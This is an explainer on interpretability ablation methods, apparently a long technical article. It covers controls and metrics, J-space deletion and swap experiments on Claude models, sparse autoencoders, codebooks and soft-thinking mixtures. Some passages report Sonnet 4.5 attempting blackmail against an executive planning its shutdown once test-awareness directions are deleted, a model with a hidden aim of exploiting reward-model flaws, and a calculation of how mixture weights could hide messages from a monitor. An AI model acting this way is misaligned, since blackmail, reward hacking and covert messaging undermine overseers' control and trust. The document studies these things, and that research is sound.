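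Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, used this procedure on the name task in GPT-2 small. They measured the margin, the difference between the logits of the right and wrong names. Ablating the three main heads lowered the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers also clamped these eight heads, the margin fell by a further 0.57. The total drop was thus about 0.85, three times the 0.28 measured without clamping.

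The backup heads kept about 80% of the growth in their importance when normalization was frozen, so rescaling does not explain most of the compensation.

Clamping tests different claims depending on what researchers hold fixed. McGrath and colleagues' direct effect is the extreme case, in which everything except the ablated layer stays fixed. In a sufficiency test, clamping the readable part in all later layers prevents the removal of the remainder from corrupting it, but also gives the model the answer, which is in the readable part of late layers. If researchers restore "8" there from the unmodified run, the model will output "8" even if it couldn't have worked that out from "spider" itself. They should stop clamping before the answer becomes readable, or let the model compute the later readable parts itself.

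### Random and matched-size controls

Any large enough disturbance lowers a model's score, so researchers need to know how much damage an arbitrary one would do. The usual control removes the same number of random directions. If deleting ten token directions lowers accuracy by 40 points and deleting ten random ones lowers it by 1, the choice of directions seems to matter.

But that comparison favors the token directions, because the researchers picked them for matching the hidden state. Suppose the state has 4,096 entries and the ten token directions account for 9% of its squared length. Ten random directions account for only 10/4,096, or 0.24%, on average, so the control removes a vector about one-sixth as long. Removing 9% takes about 369 random directions. A fair necessity test includes both controls, one that removes the same number of directions and one that removes the same share of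 the squared length.

Another way to match the size of the deletion is to add a random vector as long as the removed part, but this lengthens the state, while deletion shortens it. If the state has length 10 and the removed part has length 3, deletion leaves a vector of length $\sqrt{100-9} = 9.5$. Adding a random vector of length 3, which will be almost perpendicular to the state, gives $\sqrt{100+9} = 10.4$. Normalization then amplifies the rest of the state after deletion and shrinks it after the addition. Rescaling both results to the same length removes this difference.

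As a control for a sufficiency test, researchers keep an equally large random piece of the hidden state and discard everything else. If the model performs as well with 369 random directions as with ten words, its performance is no evidence that those words in particular matter.

Gong and colleagues' study shows why one random draw is not enough. Clamping eight random heads after the ablation lowered the margin by 0.27 on average, with a spread of 0.37. A single draw could therefore have suggested either no effect or an effect as large as the known backups had.

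Their method looks for backup heads by ranking heads by how much more each one matters after the main heads are removed. To test whether any equally harmful ablation would produce the same ranking, they searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept as controls the 16 that best matched the real set in the harm done, the shift in the output and the depth in the network. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, removing these sets identified the known backups with a score of 0.40, compared with about 0.94 for the real set. An equivalent control for lens directions would compare "spider" with random directions that lower the score just as much, to see whether only "spider" changes the answers in the expected way.

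### Measures of performance

**Accuracy above chance.** For a task with right and wrong answers, retained performance is

$$R = \frac{\text{ablated accuracy} - \text{floor}}{\text{clean accuracy} - \text{floor}},$$

where "clean" refers to the unmodified model. If accuracy falls from 90% to 60% on questions with four options, guessing gives a floor of 25%, and $R = 35/65$, or 54%. Without the floor, it would look like 67%. The floor is not always the rate of blind guessing. Nam and colleagues worked with a small network that predicts which features an animal has. Most features are absent, so a network that always answers "no" would often be right. They therefore multiplied the accuracy on features that are present by the accuracy on absent ones and took the square root, which gives such a network a score of zero.

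**Top-1 agreement** is the share of positions at which the ablated model ranks the same token first as the unmodified model. It needs no answer key, so it works on any text. But it doesn't measure how confident the model is. If the probability of "8" falls from 99% to 40% and "8" stays on top, the score doesn't change, while a fall from 51% to 49% counts as a failure if another token overtakes "8".

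**KL divergence.** Comparing the two output distributions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence picks up such changes. Suppose the unmodified model gives "8" a probability of 0.9 and "6" a probability of 0.1, and the ablated model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Top-1 agreement is perfect, but the divergence is

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.6} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.4} = 0.23.$$

The measure has no natural passing threshold, and it penalizes any change from the original output, even an improvement. But it is useful for detecting side effects. Gong and colleagues computed it on unrelated text and got 0.09 after ablating the main heads along with the known backups, but 0.24 after ablating the main heads along with eight random heads instead of the backups.

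**Recovered loss.** A model's loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that token, so lower is better. Recovered loss places the ablated model on a scale from a floor to the unmodified model:

$$\text{recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{floor}} - L_{\text{ablated}}}{L_{\text{floor}} - L_{\text{clean}}}.$$

The floor is usually the loss after researchers ablate the entire hidden state, and papers on sparse autoencoders often report this measure. Suppose the clean loss is 3.0 and the ablated loss is 3.3. If zero-ablating the whole state gives a loss of 10.0, the result is

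$$\frac{10.0 - 3.3}{10.0 - 3.0} = \frac{6.7}{7.0} = 96\%.$$

If the researchers use mean ablation for the floor and get 5.0, the same model with the same damage scores

$$\frac{5.0 - 3.3}{5.0 - 3.0} = \frac{1.7}{2.0} = 85\%.$$

An optimal constant would lower the floor further. If it raised the loss by only a third as much as the mean does, as it did for the median component in Li and Janson's study, the floor would be about 3.67 and the recovered loss 55%. A zero-ablated model often predicts worse than one that ignores the text and guesses common words, so almost anything looks good by comparison. The raw losses are harder to misread. A rise from 3.0 to 3.3 multiplies the typical probability of the correct token by $e^{-0.3}$, or 0.74.

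### How an average can hide total failure

All four measures are averages, and over ordinary text most of the average comes from tokens that are easy to predict from the last few words. Take 1,000 positions with a clean loss of 3.0, of which only ten need the deleted content. After the ablation, the loss on those ten rises to the zero-ablation floor of 10.0, while the other 990 stay the same. The average loss is

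$$\frac{990 \times 3.0 + 10 \times 10.0}{1{,}000} = 3.07,$$

and the recovered loss is $(10.0 - 3.07)/7.0 = 99\%$. On the ten positions that matter, it is zero. A stricter floor doesn't help. With the mean-ablation floor of 5.0, total failure on the ten gives an average of 3.02, which is again 99% recovered.

Something like this could easily happen with the J-space. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that Claude can speak fluently with its J-space suppressed but struggles with more complex internal reasoning. Researchers therefore need to score the demanding positions separately. They can choose these positions by task, such as the answers to multi-step questions, or by how much the component contributes there, as Rushing and Nanda did with their top 2% of tokens. They should make the choice using the unmodified run, because picking the positions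 where the ablation did the most harm guarantees that it will look harmful.

### What to report

Readers can judge an ablation only if the researchers report at least:

- the method that produced the split, and the number of directions in the readable part;
- the layers and positions of the replacement, and whether it included the first position;
- the replacement value, the texts used to compute it, and the result with at least one other value;
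- whether normalization was frozen or recomputed;
- the length of the removed part and of the whole state before and after the ablation;
- the damage from random directions equal in number and from random removals equal in size, with the spread over several draws;
- which components they clamped, if any, and in which layers;
- the clean score, the ablated score and the floor as raw numbers next to any percentage;
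- the score on positions that need the deleted content, separately from the average over ordinary text.

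## Removing the readable part: the 2026 experiments on Claude models

Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which also includes a large necessity test. They treat the J-space as the readable part of the hidden state, delete its strongest contents while Claude Sonnet 4.5 is running, and see which abilities the model loses. They compare the J-space to conscious access in humans, but none of the results below depends on that comparison.

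### Deleting ten directions at every position

At each token position in every layer of a chosen band, Gurnee and colleagues found the ten tokens whose lens directions were most active and set the hidden state's projection onto those directions to zero.

The researchers made one exception for tokens among the unmodified model's ten most likely outputs, whose directions they left in place. In the spider sentence, this kept the direction for "8". If they had deleted it, a wrong answer might have meant only that Claude could no longer say "8", even if it had worked out the number.

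The researchers used three strengths of deletion (light, medium and heavy), which differed in the range of layers they covered. As a control, they deleted random directions over the medium range. They first tested the deletion on two-hop questions like the one about the spider. The unmodified model answered nearly all of them correctly. The deletion lowered its accuracy significantly, and the heavy version brought it close to zero.

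On ordinary text, the deletion changed Claude's next-token predictions much less at most positions. In the study's examples of changed predictions, Claude had to infer something about the context, such as the topic of a clinical paper or the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. Without the ten directions, it still wrote something plausible, but not specific to the context.

### Fourteen tasks

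Gurnee and colleagues then ran fourteen tasks, with unmodified Haiku 4.5, a smaller Claude model, as a reference.

| Effect on Sonnet 4.5 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Little or no loss, even under heavy ablation | Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), picking the odd one out, finding an answer in a passage (SQuAD), classifying sentiment, judging whether a sentence is acceptable English (CoLA) |
| Score well below that of unmodified Haiku 4.5 | Decoding a Caesar cipher, completing analogies, summarizing, trivia questions (TriviaQA), two-hop questions, translating, writing sonnets |
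| Much larger loss without written reasoning than with it | School math problems (GSM8K), which count as two tasks because Claude answered them both directly and after writing out its steps |

The deletion is unlikely to have simply weakened Sonnet overall. Sonnet translated worse than Haiku after the deletion, and a general decline that large should also have lowered its performance on exam questions, which hardly changed.

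The math problems are the most informative comparison because both conditions used the same questions. The researchers think that when Claude writes out its steps, it puts into text what it would otherwise have to hold in the J-space.

The researchers' explanation for the rest of the table is that the tasks in the first row need only shallow classification, comparison or recall, while those in the second require Claude to produce something based on what it has inferred. Trivia questions fit this poorly. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists recalling simple facts among the things that don't involve the J-space, yet the score on TriviaQA fell below Haiku's. MMLU also tests knowledge, and there the score held up. (Some trivia questions describe a person or place indirectly, which would make them small multi-step puzzles.)

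Another possible explanation is that the deletion impairs finding an answer much more than recognizing one. All five tasks in the first row let the model choose from a few options, as MMLU does, or copy from the prompt, while those in the second row require words that the prompt doesn't supply. The exception for likely outputs could add to this difference because it protects only the next token. That token is the whole answer if the answer is "B", but in a summary, words planned further ahead can still be deleted. Researchers could test this explanation by asking the same questions with and without answer options. The math result counts somewhat against it, since written reasoning requires far more free writing than a bare answer, yet the deletion impairs it less.

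Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict whether an arbitrary task will need the J-space. They also suggest that one could define automatic processing as whatever runs without it. But then it would be true by definition that the model can still do automatic tasks after the J-space is deleted, so the battery would no longer be evidence for that claim.

The experiments also don't show that the surviving tasks need no readable content. The researchers deleted ten directions, although about 25 are typically active, and they spared the likely outputs. The review that Anthropic requested also predicted that deleting a lens direction would remove only a fraction of the concept. Claude may therefore have answered the exam questions using readable content that the deletion missed.

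Deleting more would not necessarily resolve the question. In an experiment with open-ended writing, the researchers used only ten directions and layers 38 to 54, because more directions or later layers tended to make the text incoherent. On Haiku 4.5, the text lost coherence before its content changed in any interesting way. Whether Claude stays fluent without its J-space therefore depends on the model and the strength of the deletion.

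### Swapping one concept for another

If a model fails after losing ten directions, we know that something in those directions mattered, but not what. A swap gives more specific evidence. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed Claude's answer from 8 to 6, and an arbitrary disturbance would be unlikely to produce the number of legs on an ant.

The researchers repeated this with 50 two-hop questions, choosing each replacement concept at random from the same category. They counted a swap as successful only if the answer that fits the new concept became the model's top choice. This happened in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, the largest of the three.

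The direction for "spider" might already contain a little of "8", in which case the swap would change the answer without changing the reasoning. To check, Gurnee and colleagues applied swaps at different depths. Swapping the intermediate took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer, so the model seems to use "spider" before it computes the number of legs.

A rhyming couplet gives similar evidence. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," Claude continued "Prepared to face the coming fight." Replacing "fight" with "light" in the hidden states made Claude write "morning light" instead. "Morning" comes before the rhyme word, so Claude had used the planned rhyme to choose it.

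The researchers also tested whether one representation can serve several purposes. When they replaced the representation of "France" with that of "China" in questions about the country's capital, language and continent, Claude gave the right answer for China each time. Across four categories with four kinds of question each, 76 of 192 swaps (40%) succeeded. Swaps worked far more often for countries (42 of 48) than for months, animals and number words combined (34 of 144), and none worked for number words. Doubling the strength of the swaps raised the total number of successes to 101.

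The swaps failed mostly when the original concept was only weakly present along its lens direction. The researchers suggest that swaps of small numbers may have failed because Claude computes with them outside the J-space, or because it represents them in directions that don't match the tokens for the number words. In the second case, a better lens might make some of these swaps succeed.

### A concept's readable part and the rest of it

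These swaps show that lens directions can change an answer, but other directions might work just as well. Gurnee and colleagues therefore built representations of concepts without the lens, split each into a J-space component and a remainder, and swapped one part at a time.

The researchers did this in two settings. In the first, Claude thinks of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then names it. They took the hidden state just before Claude's reply to "Tell me about X" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. The J-space component consisted of up to 16 lens directions, and they scaled all the swaps to the same size. In the second, Claude answers two-hop questions. They averaged hidden states over prompts that imply the same intermediate through different clues, subtracted the average over all intermediates, and allowed up to 25 lens directions.

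| | Naming a chosen item | Two-hop questions (90 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as success | New item among the top five outputs | New answer ranks first |
| J-space share of the concept's variance | 6–7% | 10–15% |
| Swap along raw lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| Swap of the J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Swap of the remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Swap of the remainder with the J-space clamped | 0% | 6% |

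In both settings, most of the concept's representation lies in the remainder, but swapping the small J-space component changes the answer far more often than swapping the remainder does. The effect is larger in the naming test, where some of it follows from how the researchers built the lens. On the two-hop questions, the 28% result shows that the remainder also contains usable information about the intermediate.

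If researchers replace "China" with "France" only in the remainder, later layers may work out "France" from it and write it into the J-space. Clamping the J-space prevents this, and success falls from 28% to 6%. The drop is evidence that this information reaches the answer partly through the J-space.

The 6% shows only that the answer rarely follows the remainder over the J-space when the two conflict. Clamping supplies "China" in the J-space at every layer while the remainder indicates "France", so the result doesn't show how often the answer would follow the remainder without that conflict. To measure that, the researchers would have to set the J-space coordinates to a neutral value while swapping the remainder.

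### Does the definition of the lens guarantee the result?

The lens picks out directions by their average effect on the model's output, so one might object that deleting them would inevitably change the output. Gurnee and colleagues accept part of this objection, saying they expected the lens to have some relationship to what Claude reports simply because of how they built it.

The objection is weaker for the reasoning results. The researchers did not delete the likely outputs, and the deletion that ruined two-hop answers barely affected multiple-choice exams. The definition also doesn't explain why swapping an intermediate should take effect earlier than swapping the answer.

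Another experiment separates saying a word from using the concept. Claude read sentences that imply something without naming it, such as a description of a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. It then had to name either the country described or a different one. Deleting the direction for "France" in layers 75 to 92 made Claude less likely to say "France" in both cases, as expected from the direction's definition. Deleting it in layers 38 to 54 hardly affected Claude's ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to name a different country. This increase is hard to explain if a lens direction is only a tendency to say a word. The experiment used 63 items, and an equally large change to another concept from the same category had a much smaller effect.

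The researchers also disrupted the J-space without deleting any lens directions. They switched off 1% of the attention heads in the middle layers, choosing the heads that most faithfully copy lens directions from one position to another. At the most affected layers, only 67% of the lens's top 25 words stayed in the top 25, compared with 86% when they switched off the same number of random heads instead. Claude's next-token prediction changed at just 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads. But when the researchers added a concept such as "lightning" to the hidden states and asked Claude what it noticed, switching off the chosen heads cut how often it reported the concept correctly from 54% to 9%. Switching off random heads caused no such drop.

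For the fourteen tasks, the researchers describe a control with random directions, but not one that removes an equally large part of the hidden state. They did match the size of the change in their experiment with open-ended writing. There, deleting lens directions made Claude's descriptions of feelings flatter and more mechanical, while equally large changes along other directions left the style nearly normal.

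Matching random directions to lens directions in size may not be enough, because the middle layers amplify lens directions much more. If random directions that disturb ordinary text just as much left the model's answers to two-hop questions intact, it would be clearer that those answers depend on the concepts in the J-space and don't simply fail under any strong disturbance.

### The choice of layers

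Gurnee and colleagues say the J-space plays its special role from about layer 38 to layer 92 on their percentage scale. They chose this range after looking at several statistics, such as how sharply the lens favors a few words and how long the same word stays on top across neighboring positions. They call their choice of endpoint "somewhat post-hoc". Choosing a range after inspection can make later results look better than they would on a new model. Because most of the statistics come from the lens, a boundary could also reflect where the lens starts to work rather than a change in the model.

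To test the lower boundary without the lens, the researchers blended the input vectors of two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", varying the blend in small steps from one country to the other. In early layers, the hidden state changed gradually with the blend. From about layer 38, it stayed close to its value for one country as the blend changed, then switched abruptly to its value for the other.

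This test is somewhat more persuasive because outsiders had proposed something like it. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) suggested presenting inputs of graded strength and looking for an all-or-none response. Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists whose theory of the brain inspired the study, note that the analysis appeared after they had written their first draft.

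The result is better evidence for a change in the middle of the network than for a boundary at exactly layer 38. The transition sharpened over roughly layers 21 to 42 in both the J-space and the remainder, though somewhat later in the remainder. The result also does not test the upper boundary.

Arithmetic provides another way to check the lens against an intervention that doesn't rely on it. For "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7", the lens shows 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers of Opus 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues altered each number by adding the difference between two average hidden states, for instance one from prompts where the first sum was 21 and one from prompts where it wasn't. Altering 21 changed the answer at around layer 71, altering 42 at around layer 79, and altering 49 only in the last few layers. The lens first shows the numbers clearly at these depths, though this is a single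 calculation.

Across the fourteen tasks, the choice of layers matters more for the results where performance fell than for those where it held up. Exam scores hardly changed even under the widest disruption the researchers tried. Scores on two-hop questions fell to near zero under the heavy deletion, but the random control covered the medium range.

### Deleting words that people chose

The lens's inventors can't make sense of its top words at some positions and layers. They don't know whether these words are noise, fragments of longer concepts or real content they don't recognize, and they haven't measured how often this happens. The necessity test deletes the ten most active directions whether or not anyone can interpret them, so part of the damage may come from directions that count as readable under the method but that no one can interpret.

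Other experiments avoid this problem by deleting only the directions for words that the researchers picked for their meaning. In one, Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Without any deletion, the model said in its reasoning that this was a test in 71% of runs, and it attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. When Gurnee and colleagues deleted the directions for 28 tokens such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", the model called the situation a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 (7%).

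Claude still refused in most runs, on ethical grounds. The comparison would be stronger if the researchers had also deleted 28 unrelated words. Still, the words they did delete are recognizably about tests, and removing them changed what Claude said and did in the way their meaning suggests.

In a better-controlled experiment, the researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to write a reflection on ethical principles whenever someone interrupted a task to ask for one. They then tested it, without asking for reflections, on 27 long transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and had faked one. The model had to summarize the agent's progress. Training lowered the average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. Deleting the directions for 176 words about ethics and reflection from the trained model raised the score to 0.22. The same deletion left the untrained model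 at 0.25, so it doesn't simply make models less honest.

On a second test, where the model's instructions contained a hidden request to deceive users, the deletion reversed only part of the gain. Training had lowered the model's score from 0.38 to 0.05, and the deletion raised it to 0.23. The deletion also raised the untrained model's score, from 0.38 to 0.48, so some of the effect was not specific to the training.

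### Checks by others

In the invited commentary, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replicates some of the findings on an open-weight model. *JLence* independently checks the calculation. Its code passes three exact tests, and its Jacobian matches the effect of directly making small changes to the hidden states to within about 1–2%. This makes a simple error in the basic method unlikely.

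However, neither a correct calculation nor the word lists that *J-Space* reproduced on an open model can confirm the deletion results. Outsiders can't rerun the fourteen tasks on Sonnet 4.5, but they could run the same test on open models. Gurnee and colleagues published their code and prompts, though they don't know whether smaller models have an equally rich J-space.

### What the remainder still does

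Much of what lies outside the J-space seems to be routine information about the text. Gurnee and colleagues examined sparse autoencoder features, excluding those that merely trigger a particular next word, and found that at most about 15% of the rest lined up with a few lens directions. The poorly aligned features tended to track details such as the loop variable in code or the first digit of a page range in a citation. A model needs such details to continue a text correctly, which fits with how little the deletion affected ordinary predictions.

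The remainder also seems to follow the actual text more closely than instructions about it. When the researchers told Claude to imagine that some JavaScript code was Python, "python" rose in the lens's output, but a probe for Python code in the remainder barely moved, although it responded strongly to real Python code. They found the same pattern for verb tense, parts of speech and capitalization.

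But the remainder takes part in some multi-step reasoning too. To diagram how Sonnet 4.5 computes "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7", the researchers split the hidden state at each layer and position into a few lens directions and a remainder, then estimated how much each part influenced the next. The later steps are partly visible in the J-space, where swapping "doubled" for "tripled" changed the answer from 49 to 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7. The first addition is not visible there, since the number 21 appears already computed and swapping "4" or "17" in the J-space has almost no effect on the answer.

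Dehaene and colleagues point to earlier work by the same group, in which a model's explanation of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it had actually added them. That would make sense if the model does the addition outside the part of its hidden states that it can describe.

Gurnee and colleagues did not run a sufficiency test. The diagram is the closest they come to one, and it shows most of the influence on the answer passing through the remainder. If the first addition happens in the remainder, a model reduced to its J-space before that step might never reach 21.

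## Keeping only the readable part

The experiments on Claude show what the model loses when its readable content is removed, but not how well it would perform with only that content. Researchers have tried replacing the full state with four kinds of readable content: sparse autoencoder features, codes from a learned codebook, weighted mixtures of words, and English descriptions.

What such a sufficiency test can show depends on whether they also retrain the model. Write $r(h)$ for the readable replacement of a hidden state $h$, and $L(\theta, r)$ for the loss of a model with weights $\theta$ that receives $r(h)$ in place of $h$. If $\theta_0$ are the original weights and $L_0$ is the original loss, the two possible costs are

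$$\text{frozen cost} = L(\theta_0, r) - L_0, \qquad \text{retrained cost} = \min_\theta L(\theta, r) - L_0.$$

The second can't exceed the first, because $\theta_0$ is one of the options in the minimum. Suppose a model stores "spider" in a direction that $r$ leaves out. With frozen weights, it will fail the spider question, but retraining can move "spider" into a direction that $r$ preserves, and the model will then pass. Passing shows that a model with readable states can answer the question, but "spider" was still unreadable in the original model.

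### Sparse autoencoder and transcoder features

Researchers use a sparse autoencoder to replace the hidden state at every position of one layer with its reconstruction from a few active features. Any information from the text must then pass through these reconstructions to reach the answer. The layers before and after them can still work in ways nobody can interpret.

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations, without changing GPT-4 itself. When they replaced the activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's training compute. Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so even this large drop in performance can look small as a percentage of recovered loss.

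*SharedSAE* (2026) and *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) use the stricter mean-ablation floor for that percentage. The second paper notes that the average already contains the most common features, so the percentage measures only what an autoencoder recovers about particular tokens.

A transcoder approximates a model's computation rather than its hidden state. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic replaced all of a model's feed-forward blocks with a cross-layer transcoder and kept the attention blocks. Each transcoder feature takes the hidden state at one layer as input and contributes to the feed-forward outputs at that layer and later ones. With the largest transcoder, an 18-layer model gave the same top token as the original about half the time. This test is harsher than Gao and colleagues' because it replaces part of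 every layer, so the errors add up.

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues added the transcoder's errors back in and fixed the attention patterns at their original values, which made the output match the original model's exactly. This helps researchers trace how features influence one another. But the errors contain whatever the features miss, so the match is no evidence that the features alone are enough to reproduce the output.

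Šekrst and Geld (2026) raise a more basic problem in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. Two different mechanisms can produce the same outputs on every test, so a replacement that matches the original model's outputs may still work differently inside. They give more weight to interventions on the original model. For example, Claude Haiku 3.5 named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, but answered "Sacramento" after researchers replaced the feature for Texas with one for California. Like the swap of "spider" for "ant", this supports the claim that the model uses the feature, but it doesn't show whether the readable part is complete.

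The training objective also doesn't reward features for being easy to name. A strict sufficiency test would keep only the features with a description that passed the checks against chance, and performance would presumably drop by more than the figures above.

### What the features leave out

In *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological* (2024), Wes Gurnee tested whether the part that an autoencoder misses matters more than random noise. He replaced hidden states of GPT-2 small with either their reconstructions or random vectors at the same distance from the originals. The reconstructions changed the model's predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much, as measured by KL divergence. The later layers are therefore unusually sensitive to the directions of these errors. The autoencoder may have left out features that the model uses, or it may distort the state systematically.

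In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Engels and colleagues studied these errors and found that a simple linear map from the hidden state predicted about half of the error vector and more than 90% of the variation in its length. Larger autoencoders mostly did poorly on the same contexts as smaller ones. The half that the linear map couldn't predict seemed to contain fewer undiscovered features, which makes it doubtful that adding features would eventually capture everything.

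An entire concept can also be missing. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had been trained to have a hidden aim of exploiting known flaws in reward models, the automatic graders used in training. One supposed flaw was a preference for recipes with chocolate. A sparse autoencoder trained on general text had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea of a biased grader, which connected this habit to the others. The paper's own method describes hidden states in English, and its descriptions did include that idea. Keeping only the autoencoder's features would have deleted the concept that an auditor most needed to find.

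### Codebook features

Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, retrained models to work with a fixed stock of vectors, called codes. A codebook takes the output $a$ of an attention head or feed-forward block, finds the $k$ codes that point in the most similar directions, and passes on their sum:

$$a \;\rightarrow\; \sum_{i \in S} c_i, \qquad S = \text{the } k \text{ codes with the highest cosine similarity to } a.$$

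A code is either on or off, so a reader doesn't have to interpret how strongly it is active. Retraining uses the ordinary next-token loss plus a term that keeps the chosen codes close to the vector they replace.

For a model with 410 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia articles, the results were as follows:

| Model after fine-tuning | Loss | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 410 million parameters, no codebook | 2.41 | 50.5% |
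| 160 million parameters, no codebook | 2.72 | 46.8% |
| Codebooks on attention heads, $k = 8$ | 2.74 | 46.7% |
| Codebooks on attention heads, $k = 64$ | 2.55 | 48.4% |
| Codebooks on feed-forward blocks, $k = 100$ | 3.03 | 42.5% |
| Codebooks on feed-forward blocks, 16 groups with $k = 64$ | 2.57 | 48.5% |

Limiting each attention head to eight codes hurts performance about as much as shrinking the model to 160 million parameters. However, none of these models fully tests sufficiency, because each has codebooks on only one kind of block, and the other kind can still add any vector to the hidden state.

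The comparison model also matters. A one-layer model with attention codebooks reached a loss of 1.66 on children's stories, worse than the 1.57 reached with the same training and no codebook. Comparing it with the original model, which had a loss of 1.82, would make the codebooks look like an improvement, but the original hadn't had the extra training.

Tamkin and colleagues mention in a footnote that they first tried training only the codebooks and left the model's own weights unchanged, but performance was much worse. Much of the codebook models' performance therefore comes from the weights adapting to the codes, so their success is weak evidence that the original models had such discrete states.

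Whether people can read the codes depends on the task. In an artificial task, a small model continued sequences produced by a machine with 100 states. With one code per codebook, individual codes identified the machine's state with 97.1% precision, compared with 70.5% for the best neurons. Swapping the codes for one state with those for another moved the predictions almost entirely to the new state. But only 64% of the transitions this one-code model wrote were valid, compared with 97% for the original model. Using 128 codes at a time raised the share to 96%, but a reader would have had to interpret all 128 at each point. In the larger language model, many codes "appear uninterpretable at a glance", according to a summary by the Stanford AI Lab.

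### Mixtures of word vectors

When a model writes a chain of thought, it picks one token at each step, and that token's vector from the input table becomes the next input. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Thinking*, skip the choice. If $p_k$ is the probability of token $k$ and $e_k$ its input vector, the model receives

$$\tilde{e} = \sum_k p_k\, e_k.$$

A step that is 60% "spider" and 40% "insect" thus enters the model as a blend of both vectors. The method drops unlikely tokens before blending, and the model writes its final answer as ordinary text. The model is not retrained to handle such blends, so it can start to repeat itself. The method therefore ends the reasoning once the model's predictions have been confident for several steps in a row.

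Blending raised the average accuracy of QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, from 83.8% to 86.3% on four math and science benchmarks and made its reasoning chains 12% shorter. Nearly two-thirds of the accuracy gain comes from AIME 2024, a competition with only 30 problems. Always picking the most likely token, without blending, raised the average to 84.7%.

We can learn little about hidden states from this high score. A mixture of tokens can carry more information between steps than the single token passed on in an ordinary chain of thought. But the model also keeps its hidden states from earlier positions and can access them through attention. It could store "spider" in an unreadable form at one position and retrieve it later, whatever the mixture contained.

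Models without special training also seem to make little use of the blend. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) compared how these models process blended and single tokens, and found cosine similarities above 0.99 and almost no difference in the output distributions. It adds that a blend of "(" and "{" reflects uncertainty about punctuation, not two lines of reasoning being explored at once. The title of *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025), another study of Soft Thinking, suggests the same.

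Deng, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition*, trained a model to use mixtures. Their procedure has four steps:

1. They cut a written chain of thought into segments and insert a placeholder after each.
2. They take the final hidden state $h$ at each placeholder and convert it into weights over the vocabulary, $\alpha = \text{softmax}(W_U h / \tau)$, where the temperature $\tau$ sets how evenly the weights are spread. The mixture is $z = \sum_k \alpha_k e_k$.
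3. They train the model to produce the rest of the reasoning and the answer from the question and the mixtures so far, while hiding the earlier written steps.
4. They train the model to generate such mixtures by itself, with random noise added to the target weights so that it doesn't memorize them.

They report that the resulting model beats models trained on written reasoning on six math benchmarks, with chains 2.7 to 5.5 times shorter. They chose mixtures over the raw hidden states that methods such as Coconut feed back, because raw states differ greatly from the input vectors that a model's first layers are trained to process. The benchmark results show that a model can learn to reason through word mixtures, but not that a person could tell what the model was doing by reading the most heavily weighted words in each mixture.

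### How much a mixture can carry

A simple calculation shows how far apart those two things can be. A choice among $N$ equally likely options carries $\log_2 N$ bits of information. One token from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 therefore carries at most 15.6 bits. For a set of ten different tokens, the number of options is

$$\binom{50{,}257}{10} \approx 2^{134},$$

so the set carries about 134 bits. If each token also has a weight stored with 8 bits, the weights add 80. (If they have to sum to one, only nine of them are free, and they add 72.)

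| Content of one state | Maximum information |
|---|---|
| One token | 15.6 bits |
| Ten tokens | 134 bits |
| Ten tokens with 8-bit weights | 214 bits |
| 25 tokens, the usual limit for the J-space | 307 bits |
| 25 tokens with 8-bit weights | 507 bits |
| 768 numbers of 16 bits, a raw state in GPT-2 small | 12,288 bits |

Suppose a monitor prints the ten words and leaves out the weights. The model could raise or lower each weight by one step out of 256, about 0.4% of the full range. Ten such choices can encode any of $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ messages without changing the printed list. Codebooks prevent this because their codes have no weights. But a choice of 128 codes from 20,000, as in Tamkin and colleagues' most permissive model, still carries about 1,100 bits.

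In theory, a mixture over the whole vocabulary is hardly a restriction. The scores $W_U h$ determine $h$ if the token directions span the space of hidden states, and the softmax loses only a constant added to every score, so in exact arithmetic one could normally recover $h$ from the complete list of weights. Deng and colleagues define their mixtures as vectors in the linear span of the token vectors, which excludes almost nothing, for the same reason that "vocabulary space" was useless as a filter. Taking the weights from a softmax limits how far a mixture can be from the token vectors, but not the number of directions in which it can vary. In practice, a mixture is limited because most weights are so close to zero that the computer rounds them away.

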